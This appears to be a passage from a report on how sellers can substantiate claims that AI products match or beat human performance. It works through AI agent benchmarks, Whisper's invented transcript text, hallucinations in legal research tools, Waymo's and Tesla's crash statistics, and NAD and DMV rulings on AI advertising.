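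AI agents perform similarly unevenly on work inside AI companies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks its employees assigned than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set.

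Even at the 50% level, estimates of an individual model's horizon are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would barely change the rate at which horizons double. METR's measure is therefore much better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of what one product can do reliably.

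None of these levels reflects how bad the failures are. An agent that stops to ask for help and one that deletes the customer's files both count as failing. METR warns that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. If a seller relied on a 50% horizon to advertise that its AI "does jobs that take a lawyer three days", most buyers would not expect it to fail at half of them.

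### Whisper's invented sentences

When OpenAI released its speech-transcription system Whisper in September 2022, it said the system "approaches human level robustness and accuracy" in English. Researchers usually score transcription by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. This measure counts every error equally, whether it is a misheard "the" or a word in an invented accusation of murder.

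In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked specifically for invented text. In April and May 2023, they ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper twice. The recordings came from interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a comparison group. They then checked by hand the recordings whose two transcripts differed and contained extra words.

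Whisper's transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%, contained made-up text. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of these additions harmful, or about 71. One speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript added that he had "killed a number of people". Other transcripts contained made-up names, illnesses and website addresses, often after an accurate transcription of what the person had said.

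The recordings totaled nearly 40 hours, so Whisper made up a passage about five times an hour and a harmful one nearly twice an hour. If the made-up passages averaged ten words each, they would have added only about one percentage point to the word error rate. A company could offset that increase by transcribing ordinary words slightly better and report the same word error rate as before.

The 1.4% is probably too low for these recordings, because the search would have missed any invention that appeared identically in both runs. It may be too high for ordinary speech, because more than half of the audio came from people with aphasia and inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses. But many hospital patients pause when they speak, and Koenecke's 2025 summary of *Careless Whisper* cites an Associated Press report that hospitals were using a transcription tool that adds things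 nobody said.

These results are for Whisper as it worked in spring 2023, not for the transcription systems on sale in late 2026. Sellers of those systems would need to count instances of invented text separately, in recordings like those their customers make.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

LexisNexis advertised that its research assistant, Lexis+ AI, provided "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested it and two Thomson Reuters tools on more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT‑4, a general model without a legal database, on 43%.

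The legal tools were clearly better than GPT‑4. LexisNexis could argue that its promise covered only the links, which can lead to real cases even if those cases don't support the software's answer. But many lawyers would take "hallucination-free" to mean that they could trust the answer, and that implied claim would need its own proof.

A small test can detect errors this common. At a rate of 17%, the chance of asking 20 questions and seeing no hallucination is only about 2%. The Stanford team deliberately included some difficult questions, such as ones that rested on a false premise, so its rates may be higher than a lawyer would see in a normal week. The results also date from 2024, so it would take a new test to establish how often the tools hallucinate in late 2026. No test of any size could support "hallucination-free" as a literal claim, because the upper bound given by the rule of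 three never reaches zero.

### The reply that people fail badly too

Defenders of AI products often point out that people also make terrible mistakes, such as lawyers missing deadlines or tired doctors prescribing the wrong dose. This is a good argument against demanding perfection. If the contract software made five severe errors per 10,000 contracts and lawyers made ten, rejecting it because it sometimes fails would leave customers worse off. But to make this argument, a seller needs to measure how often lawyers make severe errors as well as how often its software does.

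Equal rates of severe error can carry different risks. Suppose 10,000 cafés sign the same landlord's standard lease, which contains one dangerous clause. If each café hires a different lawyer, and each lawyer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the clause, about ten cafés will be harmed. If they all use the same software, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it misreads this kind of clause every time, the expected number harmed is still ten, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 10,000 are harmed and otherwise none are.

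Shared errors also weaken usual safeguards such as a second review, because another copy of the same model may repeat a mistake that a second lawyer would have a fair chance of catching. Rabanser and colleagues cite a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. A single official with the same misunderstanding would have reached far fewer businesses.

Researchers can measure how often copies repeat an error, and the evidence is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues found inconsistency between runs, which means that many mistakes don't recur on the next run. But GPT‑5 failed every attempt at a third of METR's mid-length tasks, which shows that many others do. People also share errors when they learn from the same textbook or copy the same template. Software has one advantage, because a developer who finds a mistake can correct it for every customer at once. That helps only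 if somebody finds the mistake before the leases are signed, so the seller should look hardest for the errors that its software repeats.

### Looking for severe errors in the contract reviewer

The seller can find most severe errors without paying for 3,000 random contracts, because only some contracts can produce them. Suppose one contract in 20 contains a clause that could ruin the customer. The software can't miss such a clause in the other 19. Of 10,000 contracts, 500 would be dangerous, so lawyers who miss ten of those miss 2%, and software that misses 90 misses 18%.

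The outside researcher could therefore collect 150 contracts with dangerous clauses, preferably from real disputes, and mix them with harmless contracts so that the lawyers don't expect a dangerous clause in every document. On average, the lawyers would miss three of the 150 and the software would miss 27. Having one lawyer review each dangerous contract would cost $67,500, and the harmless contracts and the grading would add to that. If the software missed none, the rule of three would put its miss rate below 2%, which corresponds to the original target of 10 per 10,000.

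This shortcut works only if the collected clauses are as varied and as well hidden as those in customers' contracts, and if the estimate of one in 20 is right. It also finds only the failures that the researcher thought to look for. A tool that invents a right to cancel, as Whisper invented sentences, might do so in a harmless lease, so the researcher should check the tool's output on the random sample of customers' contracts for such errors.

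Before testing, the researcher should write down what counts as a severe error, such as one that could cost the customer more than $50,000 or make the owner personally liable. The software should then review each dangerous contract five times, with the request worded differently in some runs. The seller should publish the number of severe errors beside the number of contracts, for both the software and the lawyers, and should list separately any clause the software missed in all five runs.

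## Claims that automated cars drive more safely than people

Few sellers will pay to check thousands of contracts for rare, severe errors, but companies that run driverless taxis collect similar evidence as they work, because every trip adds to the distance they have driven and a federal order requires them to report crashes. One of them, Waymo, has used these reports to publish what is probably the most thorough comparison so far between an AI system and people doing the same job.

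### RAND's 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Both worked at RAND, a US research organisation. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and RAND put the number of road deaths in 2013 at 32,719, which is about 1.09 per 100 million miles. For a fleet that has no deaths at all, the rule of three gives the distance needed for 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse:

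miles needed = 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

The distance a fleet must drive to show that it is as safe as people depends heavily on the outcome measured. People reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving about 4 million miles without an injury. For the death rate, it would need 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million with one. Showing that automated cars are safer than people takes even more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's calculation that it would take 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement in the death rate. The paper objects that RAND and two companies based such estimates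 on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

The human rate also changes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues put it at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. That rate would reduce RAND's first figure to 250 million miles.

### Which crashes Waymo counts

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Rider-only means that the car has no human driver, whether or not it has a passenger.

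Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. At first they had to report any physical contact, but in June 2025 the agency raised the threshold for reporting minor damage. Waymo takes its crash data from these public reports and groups the crashes by severity. The main groups are crashes that injured anyone, crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. For the last group, Waymo relies on police reports.

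Waymo counts crashes no matter who caused them, and it counts injuries to people outside its cars. Both choices make the comparison harder to manipulate, because the company doesn't decide who was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police data on human drivers leave out such vehicles too.

Comparing Waymo with human drivers on all collisions would be unfair to Waymo. In 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour. Human drivers rarely call the police about such minor collisions, so most of them would be missing from the human total.

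### How Waymo builds the human rate

The human side of the comparison comes from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive. Waymo adjusts these in four steps:

1. **Match the places and roads.** Waymo uses records from the counties where it operates, and includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use. It excludes freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little.
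2. **Count vehicles, not crashes.** In 2022 US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo's own total rises whenever one of its cars is in a crash, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make a perfectly average driver look nearly 80% worse than average.
3. **Match the neighbourhoods.** Crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. Waymo therefore gives each area's human crash rate a weight based on how much its own cars drive there. After its commercial launch in San Francisco, this made the human rate over 30% higher than the county average, as Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, reported.
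4. **Add crashes that people never reported.** NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. If they hear about only 68 in every 100, the true human rate is 47% higher than the recorded one, so Waymo raises it. It makes no such adjustment for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

The fourth step, the adjustment for unreported crashes, is the easiest to dispute because it applies a national estimate to a few cities, and Waymo accepts that unreported crashes may be more common in some places than in others. The adjustment raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.67, which is 82% lower than the adjusted human rate and still 74% lower than the unadjusted one.

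### What 271 million miles support

Waymo publishes its crash rates and the number of crashes it believes it avoided. The counts below follow from those figures.

| Outcome | Crashes expected from average human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
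| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These intervals account for chance in Waymo's crashes but are calculated as if the human rate were exact, so they don't cover mistakes in the four steps. Waymo's cars would be no better than average only if the estimated human injury rate were more than five times the true rate.

The evidence on serious crashes is strong but imprecise. Waymo's summary of the results described the 95% reduction as "20x fewer" crashes. Because there were only three crashes to count, the true figure could be from about 7 to 90 times fewer. "At least 85% fewer" would be less striking but easier to defend.

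Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only if the fleet has had no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the crash counts under a method that ignores fault.

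The peer-reviewed version of this work, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. The current figures apply the same methods to nearly five times the distance, and they show how uneven the improvement is:

| Crashes with any injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
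| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, so the 82% average is less reassuring for a passenger worried about whiplash than for a pedestrian.

### An independent count

Waymo has an interest in the answer, so it matters that researchers outside the company reached a similar one by a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) published their study, *Rise of the machines*, through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

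Three researchers removed minor crashes from the automated cars' total instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They started with 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies, and excluded about a quarter, such as those on private property. They then read the description of each remaining incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of the 736 remaining incidents, and counted every "maybe" against the automated cars.

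Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure.

The results vary by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, where the estimate is based on only two crashes. The study compared San Francisco's Waymos with drivers across the whole urban area, including its quieter suburbs. This mismatch, which Waymo's third step is meant to correct, may make 35% an underestimate of the improvement.

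None of the automated cars in the study had a fatal crash during the period, but this is weak evidence that they have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce only about 1.1 vehicles in fatal crashes, so average human drivers would have about a one in three chance of covering that distance without one.

### Objections to the comparison

Many robotaxis drive with nobody inside who could be hurt in a crash. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect of this on injury rates across all US companies with automated driving systems (ADS). Someone was injured in 66% of the human drivers' crashes that Jang compared and in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for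 about 42% of the difference.

Jang's estimate is about the severity of crashes, not their frequency. Waymo's best answer to the objection is its airbag figure. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Empty cars probably make the drop in injury crashes look somewhat bigger than it is, but they can't explain most of it.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider the average a fair measure of how people really drive, but not of how well a person could drive. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. We can still get a rough limit if we suppose that impaired and distracted drivers accounted for half of the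 human injury crashes and none of the miles. The other drivers would then have about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but their age explains very little of the difference in injury claims. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human drivers in recent models.

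The remaining objections concern how widely the claim applies. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The comparison also combines every software version Waymo has used without a driver, so it can't show that the latest update is as safe as the average of the earlier ones. Waymo tests that separately before each release.

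The result also doesn't apply to automated cars in general. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped its driverless service. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35% of Cruise's reported incidents were serious enough to involve the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. They couldn't calculate Cruise's crash rate because only Waymo had published the miles it drove. "Automated cars are safer than people" is therefore a much broader claim than the evidence supports. Waymo makes the narrower claim that its system is safer than the overall population of human drivers in the areas where it operates.

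### Stopped school buses

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that happens not to cause a crash. US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign to let children on or off. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video showed a driverless Waymo in Atlanta driving around a stopped bus. Austin's school district then reported 19 similar cases since the start of the school year, including five that happened after Waymo updated its software to prevent the problem.

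In December 2025 Waymo issued a software recall, which means notifying the regulator and updating the whole fleet. The Austin district reported further cases afterwards, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

The cars hit no children in these incidents, so the incidents did not add to the figures in Waymo's tables. They are shared errors of the kind discussed earlier, and those that happened after the first update show why a company should test a fix before announcing that the problem is solved.

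People also pass stopped school buses, often enough that districts fit cameras to the buses to catch them. To compare human drivers fairly with Waymo's cars, a researcher would need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered. Even if Waymo's rate were lower, a parent could reasonably expect the company to fix a known fault that endangers children.

The NTSB has also investigated a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries, as Teoh and colleagues noted. One crash is weak evidence about the crash rate, but an investigation can show whether the car made a mistake it would repeat.

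### Tesla's miles per collision

Tesla's best-known claims are about a different kind of product. Its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, brakes and accelerates, but in the version sold to car owners, a person must watch the road and take over when necessary. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) cites about 1.5 million miles per minor collision for supervised FSD and about 0.23 million for average human driving. That is 0.67 collisions per million miles against 4.3, or 85% fewer, which sounds almost the same as Waymo's result.

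Crash rates for supervised driving reflect both the software and the driver. Suppose the software alone would crash every 10,000 miles, and the driver prevents 99% of those crashes. The car would then crash once per million miles and look more than four times safer than the average driver, even though it would be unsafe without supervision. These figures can support a claim that people crash less when they use the software, but not that the software drives better than people.

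The roads may differ as well. Tesla's older safety reports compared Autopilot, a simpler system that owners used mostly on highways, with average driving on all US roads. Highways have fewer crashes per mile because they have no junctions or pedestrians. If human drivers have one crash per million miles on highways and four on other roads, and drive half their miles on each, they average 2.5. A system that drives exactly as well as they do, but covers 90% of its miles on highways, would average 1.3 and so appear 48% safer.

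*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* points out that companies generally compare their cars with average human driving, not with similar vehicles or drivers. Someone who buys a recent Tesla may be older, richer or more careful than the average driver, and the car has modern brakes and airbags. A better comparison would use the same car model on the same roads, with the software on and off. Even then, people might switch the software off in heavy rain or difficult traffic, so the hardest miles would be counted as human driving.

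Reporting miles per collision can also mislead. Waymo gives the example of one system that improves from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash and another from 250,000 to 500,000. Both gain 250,000 miles per crash, but the first cuts its crash rate by 25% and the second by half.

Tesla's public figures don't separate the effect of its software from the effects of the driver, the car and the road. Unlike Waymo, Tesla has not released mileage data detailed enough for outsiders to do so. None of this shows that the software is dangerous, and it may well make attentive drivers safer.

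### The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses companies that make and sell cars in the state, accused Tesla of misleading customers. The DMV argued that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" falsely implied that the cars could drive themselves.

Tesla's lawyer replied that the company had "clearly and consistently" told customers that the cars needed supervision, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). Tesla also argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016 and had waited too long to object, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

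Juliet Cox, an administrative judge, heard the case over five days in 2025 and ruled against Tesla. She wrote that the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Her findings also covered the name "Full Self-Driving Capability". The California DMV adopted them on 16 December, according to its announcement *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

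Cox had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV reduced the penalty by permanently setting aside the manufacturing suspension and giving Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot" or lose the right to sell cars for a month. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) reported that the sales suspension would not begin for 90 days, which left time to comply or appeal.

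In February 2026 the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had taken the required action, and the DMV did not suspend either licence.

The case was about what the names led people to believe, so the DMV did not have to decide how safely the cars drove. A perfect safety record would not have made "Autopilot" an accurate name for a system that needs constant supervision. Tesla's explanations in other material did not make the name acceptable either, just as fine print rarely corrects a misleading headline. The remedy was also stronger than those in most of the FTC's AI cases. A month without sales in the most populous US state would have cost Tesla far more than the $193,000 that DoNotPay paid, and the threat led Tesla to change its marketing within about two months. By then, though, the dispute had lasted more than three years, and Tesla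 had been selling cars under the disputed names throughout.

### What other fields can copy

Companies usually collect records from real use to find faults or satisfy a regulator, not to compare a system with people. These records seem to avoid many of the problems with benchmarks, because the tasks, users and product are real. But Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that using them to compare a system with people requires extra evidence that both faced similar conditions and had their failures recorded in similar ways.

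California used to require companies testing automated cars to report how often the automated system disengaged and a person took over. Ranking the companies by miles per takeover was unreliable, because a company could improve its position by choosing quiet roads or by telling its drivers to intervene less. The state's DMV did not present the reports as a comparison between companies.

Even mandatory crash reports can be misread. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated car was towed and 159 after which the other vehicle was. Companies tow an automated car whenever it can't resume driving itself, so the difference doesn't show that the automated cars suffered more damage. When tows were counted as a sign of severity, reversing crashes appeared to make up ten times as large a share of automated cars' severe crashes as of people's. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle,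 no reversing crashes remained.

Companies also write the descriptions in these reports. Jang had an AI model read them and compared its answers with the separate record of where each vehicle was hit. That record indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model agreed in only seven of them. Anyone who relies on a seller's own incident reports should look in them for facts that don't depend on the seller's wording.

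The seller of the contract reviewer would find some parts of Waymo's method easy to copy and others impossible.

| What the driving comparison uses | Equivalent in contract review |
|---|---|
| Miles driven | Contracts reviewed, which the seller can count and publish |
| Crash reports required by a federal order | Customers' complaints, which the seller need not report to anyone |
| Police records of human crashes | Negligence claims against lawyers, which exclude mistakes that clients never notice |
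| Injuries and airbags, visible at once | Losses that may appear years after signing |
| Public data that outsiders can recalculate | Anonymised results, if customers agree |

The second and third rows cause the most trouble. Suppose the software reviews 100,000 contracts and customers complain about 40 missed clauses. The seller might advertise an error rate of 0.04%. If customers notice only one missed clause in 20, the software missed 800, and the rate is 0.8%. Waymo can correct for unreported human crashes because NHTSA has used surveys and insurance data to estimate how many there are. Nobody has a comparable estimate for clauses that lawyers miss, so the seller could not calculate a human error rate from public records.

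The seller could create a small version of one. Each month an outside lawyer could recheck a random sample of the software's reviews, whether or not anyone had complained, and a few law firms could let the same lawyer recheck a sample of their own reviews. If the lawyer found serious mistakes in 8 of 1,000 software reviews, and 40 customers in 100,000 had complained, the seller would know that complaints revealed about one serious mistake in 20. It could then use complaints to watch for sudden changes between checks.

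Companies in an industry could share the cost of measuring human performance by agreeing on what counts as a serious mistake and collecting the human results once for everyone. They could also publish the human rate before any company releases its own results, as Scanlon and colleagues recommend for driving. Lin and colleagues warn that the company running a system usually holds the most complete data and has the strongest interest in the result. Waymo's comparison is persuasive largely because the company released its mileage and crash lists, which outside researchers could use to check whether the cars were safer.

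## Wording the claim, disclosing its basis and keeping it current

A company with good evidence can easily choose words that go beyond it. Waymo had 271 million miles of data, but it advertised "20x fewer" serious crashes based on only three crashes. The most detailed guidance on wording comes from NAD, the advertising industry's review body, because it reviews advertisements claim by claim and announces which claims the evidence supports.

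Competitors bring most of NAD's cases, but NAD opens about a fifth itself, often because consumers can't check the claims. None of the 34 self-opened cases in 2025 ended with NAD finding every claim supported, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). NAD referred two of them to the government. These results don't describe advertising in general, because NAD picks advertisements that look doubtful. NAD opened all the AI cases discussed below itself.

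### Testing the product on sale

Dorel sells bassinets that listen to a baby's cries. It advertised that its AI could "translate" them, telling parents if the baby "might be" sleepy, fussy, gassy, agitated or hungry. Kelley Drye's *NAD Decision Provides Guidance on Substantiating AI Claims* reports that NAD asked for three kinds of evidence:

1. the data that developers used to train the model
2. tests of how well the model performs on new data
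3. confirmation that this model works in the product on sale.

Dorel had all three. Its AI distinguished between types of cry with about 92% accuracy, in line with the 89% to 94% reported in existing research, and it remained that accurate after Dorel built it into the bassinets. NAD accepted the claim in March 2026. Dorel also supplied peer-reviewed research on the underlying model, which came from the Swiss company Zoundream, according to BBB National Programs' *Advertising Watchdogs Find Dorel's AI-Related Claims Supported* (2026).

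A company that buys its model from someone else can easily neglect the third kind of evidence. The model could misclassify recordings from a cheap microphone even if it classifies recordings correctly in a laboratory. Similarly, the seller of the contract reviewer can't rely on its model supplier's test results, because customers use the model through the seller's software.

Dorel's wording also fitted its evidence. At 92% accuracy, the AI misreads about one cry in 12, and parents can tell from "might be" that it will sometimes be wrong. "Knows why your baby is crying" would have overstated its accuracy. Dorel needed no human baseline because it didn't compare its product with parents.

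### "Proven", "industry-leading" and "over 99%"

SafelyYou sells a camera system that detects falls in homes for older people. The company gave the National Advertising Division (NAD) an analysis of more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 communities over five years, along with peer-reviewed papers and surveys, according to Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported* (2026) reports that NAD found certain claims about the company's safety AI supported.

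| SafelyYou's claim | NAD's finding in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Only one false alarm per sensor every two years" | Supported |
| "Falls are detected with over 99% accuracy" | Supported, but SafelyYou should disclose that it relies on a single study |
| "Proven" to reduce falls by 40% "in the senior living communities we serve" | Supported |
| "Proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs while elevating care" | Unsupported without qualification |
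| "Industry-leading capabilities and reliability" | Unsupported |

The "industry-leading" claim failed because SafelyYou had no reliable comparison with its competitors. Kelley Drye's *NAD Reminds AI Advertisers* explains that the broad "proven" claim failed because caregivers had used the system's information to change residents' care, and the studies didn't separate the AI's effect from the caregivers'. SafelyYou itself had written in a report that "no causal attribution" was possible.

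To measure what its product contributed, SafelyYou would have needed a comparison group of similar homes without the cameras. More data of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose falls drop from 100 a month to 60 in homes that install the cameras, but to 75 in similar homes that don't, because all of them hired more staff. The cameras then account for a reduction of at most 20%, from 75 to 60, however many homes the study covers.

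The claim that survived is harder to explain, since it also used the word "proven". Kilpatrick attributes its survival to the phrase "in the senior living communities we serve". But saying where falls declined doesn't establish why they declined, so a careful seller shouldn't copy that wording. "Communities using our system recorded 40% fewer falls" would report the same data without claiming a cause, though many readers would probably still infer one.

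Disclosing the basis of a claim means more than naming a source. On an undated version of its home page that cites data from 2026, SafelyYou advertised that its AI "measures care with 99.99% accuracy". The footnote reads "Internal benchmarking dashboard". A reader can't tell from this what the company measured, on how many residents or against what standard.

### Detection rates and promises of safety

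Horizon Brands sold an AI baby monitor that could alert parents when a baby cried, laughed, stood up or moved out of a set area. BBB National Programs (2025) reported that Horizon's internal tests showed about 78% accuracy for crying, 89% for laughing and 90% for the "Virtual Fence" alerts. If 78% is the share of cries that the monitor detects, it has a 29% chance of catching all five cries on a night when the baby cries five times (0.78⁵).

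The company advertised that the monitor would help "ensure" a baby's safety and let parents "rest easy". In December 2025, NAD recommended dropping that language because it promised safety when the product only gave parents information to act on. NAD also wanted Horizon to disclose prominently that the camera had to be within a certain distance and have the baby in the frame. According to Kelley Drye's *NAD Examines AI Claims*, NAD was concerned about the small sample and apparently hadn't seen the method for the movement tests.

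A higher detection rate would not have justified the word "ensure", since no test can show that a monitor never fails. The contract seller faces the same limit, because "sign with confidence" promises an outcome, whereas "flags clauses for you to check" only describes the information provided.

Some companies withdraw their claims instead of defending them. In May 2026 Kami Vision agreed to drop several claims for a fall-detection camera, including that it detected falls with very high accuracy. NAD therefore never ruled on the evidence (BBB National Programs, *In National Advertising Division Inquiry, Kami Vision Voluntarily Discontinues Claims*, 2026), and the case doesn't show how accurate the camera is. But NAD treats withdrawn claims as though it had recommended dropping them, so Kami Vision can't simply bring them back after the inquiry.

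### Users' impressions

Microsoft advertised that the share of users who "say they are more productive" with its Copilot office assistant rose from 67% at six weeks to 70% at ten and 75% after that. The figures came from a survey of 885 business users, who rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. The National Advertising Division's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) found that the survey measured perceived productivity and was not a "good fit" for an objective claim. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

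NAD decided that the word "say" could not overcome the impression given by exact percentages and time periods, though Microsoft could fairly object that the claim was literally true. The decision is strict, but a manager choosing software wants to know whether staff will get more done, not whether they will think so. Users also know that Copilot is supposed to make them productive, which may influence their answers. Those who found it useless may have stopped using it before week ten, which would raise the later percentages.

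User satisfaction is weak evidence of productivity gains. *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* (Ticong, 2025) reports on a British government pilot in which employees were largely satisfied with Copilot, but the department found no evidence that it made them more productive. The pilot doesn't rule out gains. Satisfaction is even weaker evidence for contract review, because an owner who never learns about a missed clause will still be satisfied.

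### What to put beside the claim

The FTC's guide to fuel-economy advertising, reproduced by CustomsMobile, is a useful model for AI claims. The FTC advises carmakers that use a phrase such as "great mileage" to also give the car's official miles-per-gallon rating, because the phrase can mean so many things that they are unlikely to have evidence for all of them. AI has no official rating for "as well as a lawyer", so a seller has to provide its own figures and enough detail to interpret them.

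Six facts should appear next to a claim of human-level performance:

1. **The task**, such as finding serious problems in leases, supplier agreements and sales terms.
2. **The comparison group**, with the number of people and their experience.
3. **The test and its result**, including the human score and who ran the test.
4. **The version**, named as customers see it when they buy.
5. **The date** of the test.
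6. **Known severe failures**, as numbers for both the AI and the people.

The confidence interval, the definition of a severe error and the full method can go on a linked page. If an advertisement has no room for the six facts, the seller should make a smaller claim there.

A seller doesn't have to disclose every limit. Copilot could summarise documents of up to 80,000 words and rewrite passages of up to 3,000, but Microsoft published these limits only on support pages that its claims didn't link to. NAD didn't ask for a disclosure, because Microsoft's records showed that few users exceeded the limits. By contrast, Mon describes a smart refrigerator whose owners would supposedly "always know" what was inside, although it recognised only 37 foods, a limit that almost any household would run into.

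The contract seller can check its own uploads in the same way, but it also has to consider what happens when a lease exceeds the limit. The limit may not matter much if one lease in 500 is too long and the software alerts the owner, but it does matter if the software leaves out the last ten pages without warning.

The seller should also keep a file containing the test plan, the raw results, the graders' notes and every result that counts against the claim, as the FTC's order requires of DoNotPay. *AI Washing and the Law*, an article by NAD attorney Protzmann, advises companies to keep a defensible record of benchmarks and evaluations. Contrary results can also help the seller find a fault before a customer does.

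### The slogan rewritten

Suppose the seller has run the larger study proposed earlier, in which 30 small-business lawyers and the software review 200 customers' contracts. The software finds every serious problem in 91% of the contracts, and the lawyers average 90%. With the variation assumed earlier, the difference could be from about 2.5 points in the lawyers' favour to 4.5 in the software's, so the software passes a test that allows it to be up to 3 points worse. But in the separate test of 150 contracts with a dangerous clause, the software misses 27 of the clauses and the lawyers miss three.

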